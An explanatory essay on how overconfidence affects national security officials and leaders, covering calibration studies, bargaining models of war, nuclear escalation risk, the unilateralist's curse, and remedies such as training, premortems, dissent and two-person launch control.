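The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, where lower is better. Always answering 50 percent would have scored 0.250, and 68 percent of the officials did worse than that. About 16 percent did worse than the expected score for picking probabilities at random.

They still knew something about the subjects, because the statements they thought more likely were true more often. The score for the statements they rated at 90 percent shows how overconfidence wasted that knowledge:

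Saying 90 percent: 0.57 × 0.1² + 0.43 × 0.9² = 0.354

Saying 57 percent: 0.57 × 0.43² + 0.43 × 0.57² = 0.245

An official who knew exactly how often the statements rated at 90 percent were true would have beaten the 50 percent answer by only 0.005. By saying 90 percent, the officials scored 0.109 worse than that official would have. They did better on the statements they rated at 10 percent, of which 32 percent were true. Their penalty for saying 10 percent was 0.266, compared with 0.218 for saying 32 percent.

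Friedman calculated that 96 percent of the officials would have had better scores if they had made every answer less certain. The average of 0.280 may overstate their accuracy, since it appears to include people who had just read a short warning about overconfidence. Officials who had not read it averaged 0.291 in the experiment that tested the warning.

Within each class, the officials who gave the most extreme answers also tended to have the worst scores. This is partly because extreme answers lead to worse Brier scores when people know little. Still, a minister who picks the adviser who sounds most certain is likely to get a less accurate one.

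### A tendency to say yes

The officials erred more when they thought a statement was likely than when they thought it was unlikely. Their estimates differed from the share of statements that were true by 33 percentage points when they said 90 percent and by 22 points when they said 10 percent. To test whether the wording of the statements was responsible, Friedman randomly gave officials one of two opposite versions of a question. Some estimated the chance that the armed group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more.

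The average answers to the two versions of each question should add up to about 100 percent, but across 280 questions they added up to 110 percent, and the total was above 100 percent for 244 of them. People may find it easier to imagine why a statement would be true than why it would be false, or they may tend to agree with survey statements whatever they say.

A similar tendency may have affected American intelligence analysts in 2002, when they concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. The tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman suggests that the analysts might have done better by comparing several possible uses for the tubes instead of concentrating on whether Iraq was building nuclear weapons. But intelligence agencies can fail for many reasons, and the survey can't show how much this tendency contributed to the error.

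This tendency explains only a small part of the overconfidence. Suppose it adds 5 points to every answer, which would account for the total of 110 percent. Without it, the officials would have said 85 percent instead of 90, and 5 percent instead of 10. Those answers would still be 28 and 27 points from the truth.

### Could the survey exaggerate the problem?

The choice of questions could make people look more overconfident than they are in their work. Moore and Healy note that overconfidence tends to shrink when researchers draw questions at random from a familiar subject. Friedman's statements were relevant to the officials' work, but they weren't a random sample of the judgments officials make. About 250 officials answered each statement on average, so one misleading statement could have produced hundreds of errors that look like independent evidence.

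Friedman found overconfidence in all 19 classes and in almost any subset of the questions, so a few badly chosen questions can't explain it. The questions may also have been generally harder than they looked, which is more difficult to rule out. But an official who doesn't know an answer can say 50 percent, so hard questions do little to justify complete certainty.

Asking for numbers may also make overconfidence look worse. An earlier study of national security professionals, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017), found that people became more overconfident when they had to express their estimates as numbers, especially if they were poor at the task. But in the larger survey, Friedman concluded that words and numbers gave much the same result. Statements that officials called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time, and those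 they gave a "remote chance" were true 12 percent of the time. Verbal answers are harder to score, but an error rate of 32 percent is too high for any ordinary reading of "almost certain".

Moore and Healy identify a problem in interpreting most studies of this kind. Someone who is too sure that a statement is true is also too sure of having answered correctly, so the survey can't distinguish excessive certainty from overestimating one's own performance. Researchers could distinguish the two by also asking people how many answers they thought they had got right. The survey also doesn't show whether the officials ranked themselves too high relative to others.

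### Why intelligence forecasts look different

Studies of intelligence analysts' on-the-job forecasts give a more mixed picture. David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from the Middle East division of Canada's Intelligence Secretariat and found them underconfident, meaning that the analysts were right more often than their stated probabilities implied. Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons in US National Intelligence Estimates, which are the agencies' joint reports to policymakers. The early judgments were quite overconfident, but later ones were better.

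Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner scored 99 forecasts by US analysts. They found overconfidence on some subjects, underconfidence on others and poor calibration overall. With so few forecasts, some of the differences between subjects could be due to chance. For example, if 20 forecasts each had a 70 percent chance of coming true, the share that came true would typically differ from 70 percent by about 10 percentage points through chance alone.

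Like Friedman's survey, all three studies measured certainty, but after a much longer process. Analysts can look things up, spend days on a question and specialise in one region. Colleagues and editors then read the draft and may challenge a claim that goes beyond the evidence. Friedman suggests that this process could correct, or even overcorrect, analysts' overconfidence.

Analysts may also have reasons to hedge. If a confident mistake damages a career more than a vague forecast does, an analyst who is 95 percent sure may write 80 percent. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* criticises American agencies for warning analysts about overconfidence while almost ignoring underconfidence. Analysts who follow such warnings may lower their confidence in everything, including judgments that were already too cautious. A government told that an attack is 60 percent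 likely may then prepare too little if the analysts' evidence justified 90 percent.

But editing and blame can't fully explain the underconfidence, because the same article reports that analysts were also underconfident in experimental tasks. The difficulty of the questions may matter as much. People tend to underestimate how well they will do on easy tasks, and some intelligence forecasts may be easy, such as whether a secure government will still be in power next month. An analyst who gives an 80 percent chance to events that nearly always happen is underconfident, but could still be badly overconfident when answering survey questions about unfamiliar facts.

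Discussion doesn't always make people more cautious, either. Friedman cites research in which groups with varied views reduced their members' biases, while like-minded groups became more extreme. The studies of analysts and the survey of officials used different participants, questions and procedures, so comparing them can't show how much each of these explanations contributes.

The quick survey may be the better guide for judging leaders in one respect, because senior policymakers rarely use analysts' formal methods and often rely on their first impressions. Friedman gives the example of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Senior members of George W. Bush's administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks beforehand, and assumed that American forces could easily stabilise the country. Careful analysis by lower-level officials can't correct a leader's certainty if the leader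 ignores it or never asks for it.

### Are leaders worse than their advisers?

Leaders could be more overconfident than other people because of how they get their jobs. Moore and Bazerman (2022) argue in *Leadership & overconfidence* that voters prefer confident candidates because they take confidence as a sign of ability. Voters are partly right, since confidence and performance are usually correlated, though not strongly. Moore and Bazerman cite an analysis of US presidential campaigns in which the more optimistic candidate won nine elections out of ten. Optimism may not have caused those victories, because a candidate who is likely to win has good reason to be optimistic.

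In one experiment, researchers told some people that they had done very well on a maths test and others that they had done poorly, regardless of their skill. Those told they had done well did no better on a second test. Observers knew that the researchers had given this feedback at random, but they still bet money on the more confident group.

Voters who choose leaders for their confidence may get leaders who are both more able and more overconfident. In a simple model, the confidence that voters see is the sum of a candidate's ability and exaggeration, which are unrelated and vary equally among candidates. A candidate who seems 20 points more confident than average will then, on average, be 10 points more able and exaggerate by 10 points more. This exaggeration is overconfidence only if the candidate believes it.

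If exaggeration varied twice as much as ability, and both followed a bell curve, only 4 of the 20 points would reflect ability. Moore and Bazerman warn of a "confidence arms race" in which candidates try to seem more confident than their rivals. If they all show the greatest possible confidence, voters can't use it to tell who is competent.

The argument is plausible, but the confidence leaders show can be very different from the confidence they feel. In January 2020 President Trump said that his government had the coronavirus "totally under control". In March he told the journalist Bob Woodward that he had wanted to play the danger down to avoid a panic. A researcher who relied on his speeches could have mistaken an attempt to reassure people for a sincere belief. Even in experiments, how assertive speakers sound is only weakly related to the probability they give when asked. Other leaders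 may come to believe their own boasts, which makes them more convincing.

It is also unclear whether elections select for excessive certainty about facts or for a high opinion of oneself. Friedman's survey gives a small reason to doubt that competition for senior jobs makes excessive certainty much worse, since many of the officers had won several promotions yet were about as overconfident as the online workers. Elections may differ, because voters may know a candidate mostly from speeches and advertisements, while promotion boards can look at years of an officer's work.

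### Measuring executives and politicians

Researchers often infer whether chief executives are overconfident from what they do with their own money. The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate classed executives as overconfident if they kept stock options long after they could have cashed them in at a large profit. An executive whose wealth already depends on one company has good reason to sell, so holding on suggests a high opinion of its prospects. Malmendier and Tate later found that these executives were more likely to buy other companies. The stock-option measure comes closest to capturing overestimation, although executives may sometimes keep their options to reassure investors.

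The evidence about finance chiefs is more direct. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey repeatedly asked American financial executives for a range that they were 80 percent sure would contain the stock market's return. The actual return fell within the range only 36 percent of the time, which is strong evidence of overconfidence. But a single crash can make almost everyone's range wrong at once, so thousands of answers about the same few years are less informative than they seem. Neither study shows that executives are more overconfident than their staff, because neither tested the staff.

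Politicians are harder to study, but the replication materials for *Electoral Confidence, Overconfidence, and Risky Behavior* contain data from a study with elected politicians. There seems to be no comparable set of scored probabilities for serving heads of government. Their important judgments are often secret, and they rarely state them as numbers. Even the US intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted systematic scoring of their judgments, for fear of exposing analysts to too much criticism. Every class in Friedman's study said this kind of feedback was new to them.

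A short record could show that a leader was as badly calibrated as Friedman's officials. Suppose a president gave a 90 percent chance to each of ten unrelated statements, and only six were true. A well-calibrated president would do that badly or worse only about once in 80 times. Ten probabilities could therefore be enough, if the president were willing to write them down and let someone check them.

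## Does overconfidence make catastrophe more likely?

Overconfidence raises the risk of catastrophe only if it changes what leaders do. The best-developed account of how it might do this concerns war. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that diplomatic crises usually end in war when the two sides have conflicting estimates of their bargaining power. A leader who expects to win easily will refuse a modest settlement, and if the rival also expects to win easily, there may be no settlement that both would accept.

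### How optimism can rule out a settlement

War is costly, so two governments that agreed on how it would end could both gain by settling on similar terms without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why leaders who consider these costs may still fight.

Suppose two countries dispute a prize worth 1, and each would suffer losses worth 0.1 in a war. If both correctly put their chance of winning at 0.5, each expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 0.4. If both overestimate their chance at 0.65, each expects 0.55 and demands at least that much. The demands add up to at least 1.1, so no division satisfies both.

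Political scientists speak of mutual optimism when two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100 percent. The sides can still settle if the excess is small. If both estimate 0.55, each demands 0.45 and they can agree. A settlement becomes impossible only when the excess is larger than the combined cost of fighting, which is 0.2 here. Overconfidence on one side can be enough. If one country correctly estimates 0.5 and the other estimates 0.85, their demands add up to 1.15 and they can't settle.

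A 2023 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, cites Stephen Van Evera's conclusion that some false optimism about relative power preceded every major war since 1740. But leaders may be just as optimistic in the crises they settle peacefully, and historians who know how a war ended can easily find overconfidence in what the loser said beforehand. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, cite better evidence from case studies of crises that found decision-makers' confidence was related to whether war broke out. They also cite counts in which states lost a quarter to a half of the wars they started since 1500, and most of those since 1945. But some of these states may have judged their chances correctly and attacked anyway because they found peace intolerable.

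### What a rival's willingness to fight reveals

Fey and Ramsay, in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), objected that mutual optimism would not lead rational leaders to fight, since each should learn from the other's willingness to fight. They explained why with a dice game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to bet, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nobody wins or pays anything.

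Alice rolls a 4. Bob's die could show any number, so she would win in three cases out of six and lose in two, and the bet looks good. But Bob reasons the same way and agrees only if he has at least a 4, so the best Alice can do is tie. She should therefore decline with a 4, and so should he. Once both know this, they should also decline with a 5, for the same reason. Two players who bet only with a 6 would always tie and lose the fee, so no bet takes place. Similarly, a government with an encouraging secret report about its army should consider what its rival's report must contain if the rival is ready to fight too.

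Slantchev and Tarar replied in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) that although Alice can prevent the bet by declining it, a government can't prevent a war just by declining to fight. Fey and Ramsay had assumed that either side alone could bring about a negotiated settlement. In Slantchev and Tarar's example, a state that expects 0.25 from war would, under this assumption, have to accept a settlement worth 0.2 because its rival has chosen to negotiate. In a real crisis the dissatisfied state could attack, so its rival has to offer enough to prevent that.

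The rival may not know how much is enough. Suppose that fighting again costs each side 0.1, and that a challenger has a 70 percent chance of winning if it is strong and 40 percent if it is weak. A strong challenger will accept 0.6 and a weak one 0.3. Offering 0.6 guarantees peace and leaves the other state with 0.4. Offering 0.3 leaves it with 0.7 if the challenger is weak, but leads to a war worth only 0.2 to it if the challenger is strong. If q is the chance that the challenger is strong, the low offer is better on average when

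0.7(1 − q) + 0.2q > 0.4,

or when q is below 0.6. A rational state might therefore make an offer that it thought had an even chance of leading to war.

The reply keeps mutual optimism as a cause of war, but a war is then not proof of overconfidence, because a state can judge the odds correctly, gamble and lose. Overconfidence adds wars that better judgment would have avoided. If the true value of q is 0.8 and the state believes it is 0.4, it makes the low offer and gets a war four times out of five. An overconfident leader may also learn nothing from the rival's readiness to fight, because he assumes the rival has misjudged.

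*Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) argues that when either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. It could still make war more likely. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub studied secret alliances, which can make a state stronger than its opponent realises, and concluded that the resulting mutual optimism is a plausible trigger for conflict. But their evidence concerns hidden information, and the leaders involved need not have been overconfident.

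### Misjudging escalation

Nuclear war doesn't fit the bargaining model well. If each side's losses in a war would exceed half the value of the prize in dispute, even two governments certain of victory would each accept less than half of it, so they could still agree. The losses in a full nuclear war would far exceed the value of any prize, so leaders who expected one would have strong reason to settle. The dangerous mistake is to be overconfident that a crisis or a limited war will stay under control.

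Suppose a leader gains 1 by standing firm if the crisis stays under control, and loses 50 if it turns nuclear. On average, standing firm is worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49 at a 1 percent risk, and

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.55 at a 5 percent risk.

The gamble is worthwhile only if the risk is below about 2 percent, so a leader who mistakes a 5 percent risk for 1 percent will go ahead when he should stop. In the earlier example, an error of four percentage points on each side would not have prevented a settlement.

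Leaders probably can't judge such small risks accurately, since the officials surveyed in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* were often wrong even when they were completely certain. People also tend to judge the risk of nuclear war by how easily they can picture it. The psychologist Scott Plous found that people thought a nuclear war following a conflict between the Soviet Union and NATO was more likely than a nuclear war from any cause, which is impossible. A leader who can't picture how a crisis would escalate may underestimate the risk.

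Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, gives examples of such overconfidence, including the belief that commanders could use a few short-range nuclear weapons without starting a wider exchange. Military exercises may encourage this belief by making nuclear use seem familiar. Chatham House also describes a less direct route to nuclear danger, in which a government starts a conventional war expecting an easy victory, finds that it is losing, and takes bigger risks to avoid defeat. By then its leader may understand the nuclear danger and accept it anyway.

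### Wargames and written crises

*Dead Certain* (Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, 2012) summarises an experiment the same researchers published in 2006, in which people used networked computers to play political leaders in a dispute. The men, but not the women, were overconfident about their chances of success, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. This is fairly direct evidence that overconfidence and aggression go together. But the researchers did not assign overconfidence at random, so it may not have caused the attacks. The men could have been more overconfident and more aggressive for unrelated reasons. The researchers also acknowledged that players may have been trying to win the game rather than choosing the policy they thought best.

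In the 2012 study, 130 male students and university employees in California imagined they were the US president and read about three crises. Hijackers had seized an airliner, the Taliban were regaining strength in Afghanistan, and a military officer was planning a coup against a socialist leader in Latin America. For each crisis, the participants chose to give way, negotiate or use force, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely their choice was to succeed. They chose force in 34 percent of cases and gave way in 10 percent.

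More confident participants made more aggressive choices, but the link was modest. When two participants differed on both measures, the more confident one was also the more aggressive about 60 percent of the time. General optimism about everyday life didn't predict aggression. The link between confidence and aggression almost disappeared within each party, so much of it arose because the Republicans were both more confident and more aggressive than the Democrats. But confidence still predicted aggression after the researchers controlled for political ideology.

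A more serious limit is that the study measured confidence rather than overconfidence, since nobody can know whether storming an imaginary aircraft would have worked. Even among people with perfect judgment, confidence would be linked to choosing force, because anyone who thinks force will succeed has more reason to choose it. People may also want to be surer before they choose an option with serious downsides. Johnson and colleagues rejected this second explanation, partly because Republicans were usually more confident than Democrats who had made the same choice. But none of those differences was statistically significant, and the same differences could exist even if the explanation were correct.

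### A simulation in which overconfidence pays

It is puzzling that overconfidence persists if it leads states into wars they lose. Johnson and colleagues (2011) studied why with a computer simulation of 50 states on a map of 900 provinces. Each state judged its neighbours' strength accurately but multiplied its own by a confidence factor. In each round, it picked the neighbour it had the best chance of beating and attacked if it thought it would probably win. A state with a factor of 1 attacked only weaker neighbours, while one with a factor of 4 would attack a neighbour with almost four times its resources. The states' real resources determined the odds of victory, and the winner took a province.

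Overconfident states came to dominate the map, even though their extra wars were against stronger opponents. In one typical run, the median confidence factor settled at around 4, although states with extremely high factors did badly. Many overconfident states overreached and disappeared, but a few won several wars in a row and grew strong enough to keep winning. Overconfident states also tended to attack weak neighbours that others were attacking at the same time, so the victims had to divide their forces.

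The result depends on how sure a state has to be before it attacks. When states attacked even if they thought they would probably lose, those that underestimated themselves did better, because they avoided hopeless wars. When states waited for overwhelming odds, overconfidence helped even more, because states that judged themselves accurately passed up wars they would have won. The states could not form defensive alliances, which would have helped weak states.

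The simulation suggests one reason why overconfidence might spread, but the worst outcome it included for a state was losing its territory to another. If each war had also carried a 5 percent chance of destroying every state, there would have been a 92 percent chance of that happening within 50 wars. An attitude that helps some states outlast others in small wars can still be disastrous for all of them once a large war becomes possible.

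### Cuba in 1962 and Ukraine in 2022

Chatham House treats the Cuban missile crisis as an example of overconfidence. President Kennedy's military advisers kept urging him to invade Cuba, despite the risk of nuclear war and calls for restraint from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. The advisers believed that American forces could overpower the Cuban army, and they underestimated the number of Soviet troops on the island. Historians later learned that the Soviet force also had short-range nuclear weapons.

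Poor intelligence may explain the advisers' mistake just as well as overconfidence does. Proposing military options is also part of a general's job, and the generals may have expected Kennedy to weigh the political risks himself. The Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles, so its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, might have thought placing missiles in Cuba was worth the risk even if he judged the odds correctly.

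Kennedy's judgment is harder to assess. By the same arithmetic, accepting a one in three risk of nuclear war, the lower end of his reported estimate, makes sense only if the war would be at most twice as bad as success would be good. If he held that estimate during the crisis, he was not complacent, and he must have thought that backing down was very dangerous too. If he arrived at it only afterwards, he may have underestimated the risk while he was running it. He did not order the invasion the advisers wanted, and Chatham House says the crisis turned when both leaders grew worried that they could not control escalation.

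Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is a stronger case. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Rose McDermott (2026) writes that Vladimir Putin expected the war to be over in three days, but it was still going more than three years later. She attributes this partly to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take and how much they will cost. Putin underestimated the Ukrainians' will to fight and overestimated Russian planning and technology. But McDermott notes that many others, including the American administration, also underestimated Ukrainian resolve. They had no stake in a Russian victory, so the evidence available to everyone may have been misleading.

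Rival explanations concern why Putin wanted to fight. *The Iron Dice* (Tierney, 2024) examines the link between fatalism and war, and cites Putin's address on the day of the invasion. A leader who thinks war is inevitable may attack even when his chances are poor. Leaders may also start wars to strengthen their position at home, or because they fear that a rival will break an agreement once the rival becomes stronger. Such motives could explain why Putin wanted to control Ukraine, while the expectation of a quick victory explains why force looked like an easy way to do it. Nobody knows whether he would have invaded if he had expected years of heavy losses.

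### Leaders with few constraints

A personalist leader is a ruler who makes decisions with little constraint from party, army, legislature or courts. McDermott argues that overconfidence is more dangerous in such leaders because their judgment more directly determines what their country does. They don't have to persuade a wide coalition, so they have less reason to think a decision through. They choose advisers for loyalty rather than competence, and those advisers may fear for their jobs or even their lives if they disagree. Winning power has also taught these leaders to trust their instincts.

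McDermott thinks new weapons make this worse. Leaders have little experience with how such weapons perform, and personalist leaders may have no adviser who both understands the technology and dares to explain its risks. If two rivals each believe their own technology is superior, this is another case of mutual optimism.

The argument is plausible, but McDermott builds it mainly from research on ordinary people and from individual examples. Nobody seems to have compared how accurately personalist and other leaders judge probabilities. Elected leaders can avoid unwelcome advice too. McDermott recounts that President Carter held the decisive meetings on the 1980 mission to rescue American hostages in Iran when his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, who opposed the mission, was unable to attend. Personalist leaders presumably want to stay alive, which should make them fear nuclear war. McDermott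 replies that this would not restrain a narcissistic leader who was dying, or one who believed that the enemy couldn't retaliate.

In 2012 the political scientist Jessica Weeks, whom McDermott cites, found statistical evidence that some types of regime start more military conflicts than others. Civilian dictatorships in which powerful insiders could hold the leader to account were no more likely to start conflicts than democracies. Personalist regimes and military juntas were more likely to, even though a junta's leader has to answer to his fellow officers. Constraints on a leader therefore seem to promote peace only if the people who impose them are wary of war.

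Weeks argued that personalist regimes tend to select leaders who are more willing to use force. She did not measure overconfidence, and such a leader could start many conflicts while judging the odds correctly. The conflicts in her data also include threats and minor clashes, few of which come close to a catastrophe.

If overconfident leaders caused 20 percent more crises, and these were as dangerous as the rest, the risk of nuclear war would rise by 20 percent. If the leaders also misjudged escalation and made every crisis 50 percent more dangerous, the risk would rise by 80 percent in total. The experiments and Weeks's statistics are mainly evidence about how often conflicts start. Researchers have only a few cases from which to judge the chance that a conflict turns nuclear, such as the Cuban missile crisis, and in those the leaders stopped in time.

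### When one actor is enough

With some technologies, any one of many actors can go ahead without the others' consent. For example, one government could try to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, or one company could publish an AI model that others had decided was too dangerous to release. Suppose ten actors are each able to do something that would be harmful, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it would be beneficial. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

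1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40.

This is the unilateralist's curse mentioned earlier, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named. It can occur without overconfidence, since honest mistakes in both directions are enough, and the caution of the other nine actors makes no difference. Overconfidence makes the problem worse. If it raised each actor's chance of error from 5 to 10 percent, the chance that at least one went ahead would rise to 65 percent.

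In practice the errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If all ten actors relied on the same flawed study, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of harm would be only 5 percent. The actors can also learn from one another, as Alice and Bob could. An actor who sees that nine others had the same opportunity and held back should ask what they know. But overconfident actors are the least likely to ask, and competition can rush them into acting first.

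The case for the unilateralist's curse rests on logic, not on observed catastrophes. How much the curse adds to a particular risk depends on how many actors could take the harmful action and whether anyone could stop or reverse it. A government that began spraying aerosols to cool the planet could stop, at least in the early stages, but nobody can recall a published AI model once others have copied it.

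### The cost of too little confidence

Underconfidence has drawbacks too. If any of the ten actors could veto a beneficial project, and each had a 5 percent chance of wrongly objecting, they would block it 40 percent of the time. In the bargaining example, a state that wrongly thinks a weak challenger is strong gives up 0.6 of the prize when 0.3 would have been enough. McDermott adds that a leader's confidence can win allies and make an opponent back down, citing Ukraine's need for strong alliances against Russia.

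When the possible loss is very large, too much confidence usually does more harm than too little. In the escalation example, a leader who mistakes a 1 percent risk for 5 percent gives up an average gain of 0.49. A leader who makes the opposite mistake takes a gamble that loses 1.55 on average, about three times as much.

Pessimism can also cause a catastrophe. In the earlier first-strike example, a government gained by attacking first if it thought an enemy attack was more than 60 percent likely. A leader who put the chance at 70 percent when it was really 10 percent would start a nuclear war out of fear. He would be far too sure of the enemy's intentions, but he would already expect terrible losses on his own side, so persuading him to be less confident of victory would not stop him.

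## What reduces overconfidence, or limits the damage it does?

Some remedies are meant to improve people's judgment. Others are meant to keep one mistake from causing a disaster, on the assumption that leaders will misjudge. Researchers have tested training more thoroughly than any other remedy.

### Training

In an experiment reported in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Jeffrey Friedman randomly chose 689 of the national security officials he surveyed to read a short text before answering. The text, which took two minutes to read on average, described how overconfident earlier classes had been and explained that almost all of their members would have scored better with less extreme answers. The officials who read it had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who did not (lower scores are better). Their answers were on average 23 percentage points from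 50 percent instead of 28, and this extra caution accounted for 91 percent of the improvement.

That is a good result for two minutes of reading, but officials who read the text still scored worse than the 0.250 they would have got by always answering 50 percent. They took only one survey, right after reading, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts even a week.

The Good Judgment Project provides better evidence that the benefits of training can last. It gave randomly chosen volunteers up to an hour of online training, and in each of four years their Brier scores were 6 to 12 percent better than those of untrained volunteers. The trained group was still ahead at the end of each nine-month tournament. Its members did best when they said they had started from a comparison class, for example by asking how often similar ceasefires had held. But better forecasters may have been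 more likely to do this.

Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a commercial video course that takes three to four hours. Before and after the course, 70 Canadian analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions about city populations and gave 20 ranges that they were 90 percent sure contained a city's population. Their ranges were too narrow at first, and their calibration on this task improved by 1.05 standard deviations, a large effect. They were already underconfident on the true-or-false questions, and the course increased their underconfidence by 0.37 standard deviations.

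Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had lowered the analysts' confidence without making them better at recognising when they were likely to be right. The study had no untrained comparison group, but practice alone seems unlikely to have made analysts better at one task and more biased at the other.

Training that lowers everyone's confidence helps people who are overconfident but harms those who are underconfident. Suppose a course makes everyone's answers 5 points less certain. An official who says 90 percent about statements that are true 57 percent of the time will now say 85, and the Brier score will improve from 0.354 to 0.324. An analyst who says 80 percent about events that happen 90 percent of the time will now say 75, and the score will worsen from 0.100 to 0.113. Some agencies probably employ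 many underconfident analysts, since the Canadian intelligence forecasts described earlier were underconfident. An agency should therefore score its analysts before deciding what to teach them. Friedman needed only about 20 minutes to survey a class, score the answers and give each official feedback.

General advice to be less certain is also a poor guide to rare disasters. Friedman suggests that officials who think an outcome is unlikely should put its chance closer to 40 percent than 10 percent. That would have made estimates more accurate in his survey, where many of the statements were true. But a president who applied the rule to crises with a 1 percent risk of nuclear war would greatly overestimate the danger each time.

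### Looking for one's own mistakes

Making people list reasons why they might be wrong could reduce overconfidence, but the evidence is mixed. Kelly and Mandel cite studies in which this helped, but note that there is little support for the similar technique of asking people to consider alternatives to their best guess. American intelligence agencies adopted structured techniques of this kind before anyone had shown that they worked. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, a 2004 law made them compulsory after the intelligence failures over the September 2001 attacks and Iraq.

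In a premortem, a method devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its plan has failed and explains why. This lets members criticise the plan without seeming disloyal. Collins's *The premortem* describes an experiment in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. The premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. Once the students had thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. The rise is reasonable if they had improved the plan, but the experiment did not test whether the plan would have worked.

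A red team attacks a plan or a system as an enemy would. It can expose assumptions the planners share, but only if they accept what it finds. In 2002 the US military held a large exercise, Millennium Challenge, in which a retired Marine general, Paul Van Riper, commanded the enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle to avoid electronic surveillance, attacked with missiles and small boats, and "sank" 16 American ships. The organisers refloated the fleet and restricted what he could do for the rest of the exercise. Restarting let them test other parts of the plan, but anyone who knew only the final result could have become more confident. Planners have less power over outsiders, which is part of the case for outside evaluators at AI companies.

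Averaging independent estimates can limit the damage from overconfidence without requiring anyone to admit a mistake. Suppose one adviser gives an event a 90 percent chance and another gives it 30 percent, for an average of 60 percent. If the event happens, the advisers' Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.01 and 0.49, or 0.25 on average, while the combined estimate scores 0.16. If it doesn't happen, their scores average 0.45 and the combined estimate scores 0.36. In both cases the combined estimate is 0.09 better than the advisers' average score. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, too, the median forecast was substantially more accurate than the typical participant's.

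But averaging doesn't help if both advisers say 90 percent for the same bad reason. A leader should therefore collect estimates before the advisers hear one another. Averaging can also make the estimate too cautious when advisers have different evidence. If the odds start even and two unrelated pieces of evidence would each justify 80 percent, together they justify 94 percent, but the average is still 80.

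### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

A devil's advocate is assigned to oppose whatever the group favours. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) that playing this role doesn't stimulate thought the way sincere disagreement does. Varol (2018), a commentator summarising the research, reports that groups with an appointed devil's advocate were hardly more original than groups with no dissenter. Only genuine dissent led to more and better solutions, perhaps because people can easily dismiss an argument they know is an act.

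A more demanding exercise may come closer to real dissent. Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* describes an investment firm whose staff choose a stock, spend several days writing a case against buying it, and then have to defend that case under questioning. Even real dissent may not improve results outside the laboratory. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018), which combines data from 78 articles, notes that four decades of research on disagreement among managers had produced no consistent findings.

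Leaders can also decide while a real dissenter is away. McDermott says President Carter knowingly did this with the Iran rescue mission, which his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, opposed. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* show that Carter approved the mission on 11 April 1980, while Vance was on holiday in Florida. Vance's deputy, Warren Christopher, proposed trade restrictions and a return to the United Nations, but the vice president and the national security adviser preferred a rescue.

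Vance was back on 15 April and called the rescue a serious mistake, according to the Office of the Historian's minutes of that day's meeting. He said that the Red Cross had found all the hostages well and that America's allies were about to adopt sanctions. He feared that a rescue attempt would kill as many as a third of the hostages. Carter replied that he would stick with his decision. Commanders abandoned the mission on 24 April after helicopters broke down, and eight servicemen died in a collision during the withdrawal.

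The minutes don't prove that Carter chose the date to avoid Vance, and Carter told the first meeting that he had already discussed the matter with him. But because Vance was absent, he had to persuade Carter to reverse a decision, which is harder than influencing one that is still open. A rule that no vote or decision counts until the main opponent has spoken would have helped Vance, though it would have delayed the decision by a few days.

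### Requiring a second person to agree

Two-person control prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon alone. In an American missile launch centre, two officers must turn separate keys at the same moment, and one person can't reach both. If each officer independently had a one in 1,000 chance of trying to launch without orders, the chance that both would try is one in a million. The rule offers much less protection against a false warning or a mistaken order, because both officers may believe it.

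The best evidence for requiring officers to agree before a launch comes from the Soviet submarine on which Vasili Arkhipov talked his captain out of preparing a nuclear torpedo. It is a single case, and a different third officer might have agreed with the captain. The rule also makes retaliation less certain. If two officers must agree, and each has a 95 percent chance of being alive and willing to carry out a genuine order, the chance that both are is about 90 percent. A country with many launch crews can accept that risk more easily than one with a single base.

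American two-person control doesn't extend to the president, who has sole authority to order a nuclear attack. Officers check that the order comes from the president, but nobody else has to agree that it is wise. Officers may refuse an illegal order, though they would have only minutes to decide whether it was one. Supporters of sole authority argue that a president must be able to respond before incoming missiles land, and that an enemy should never doubt that someone can give the order.

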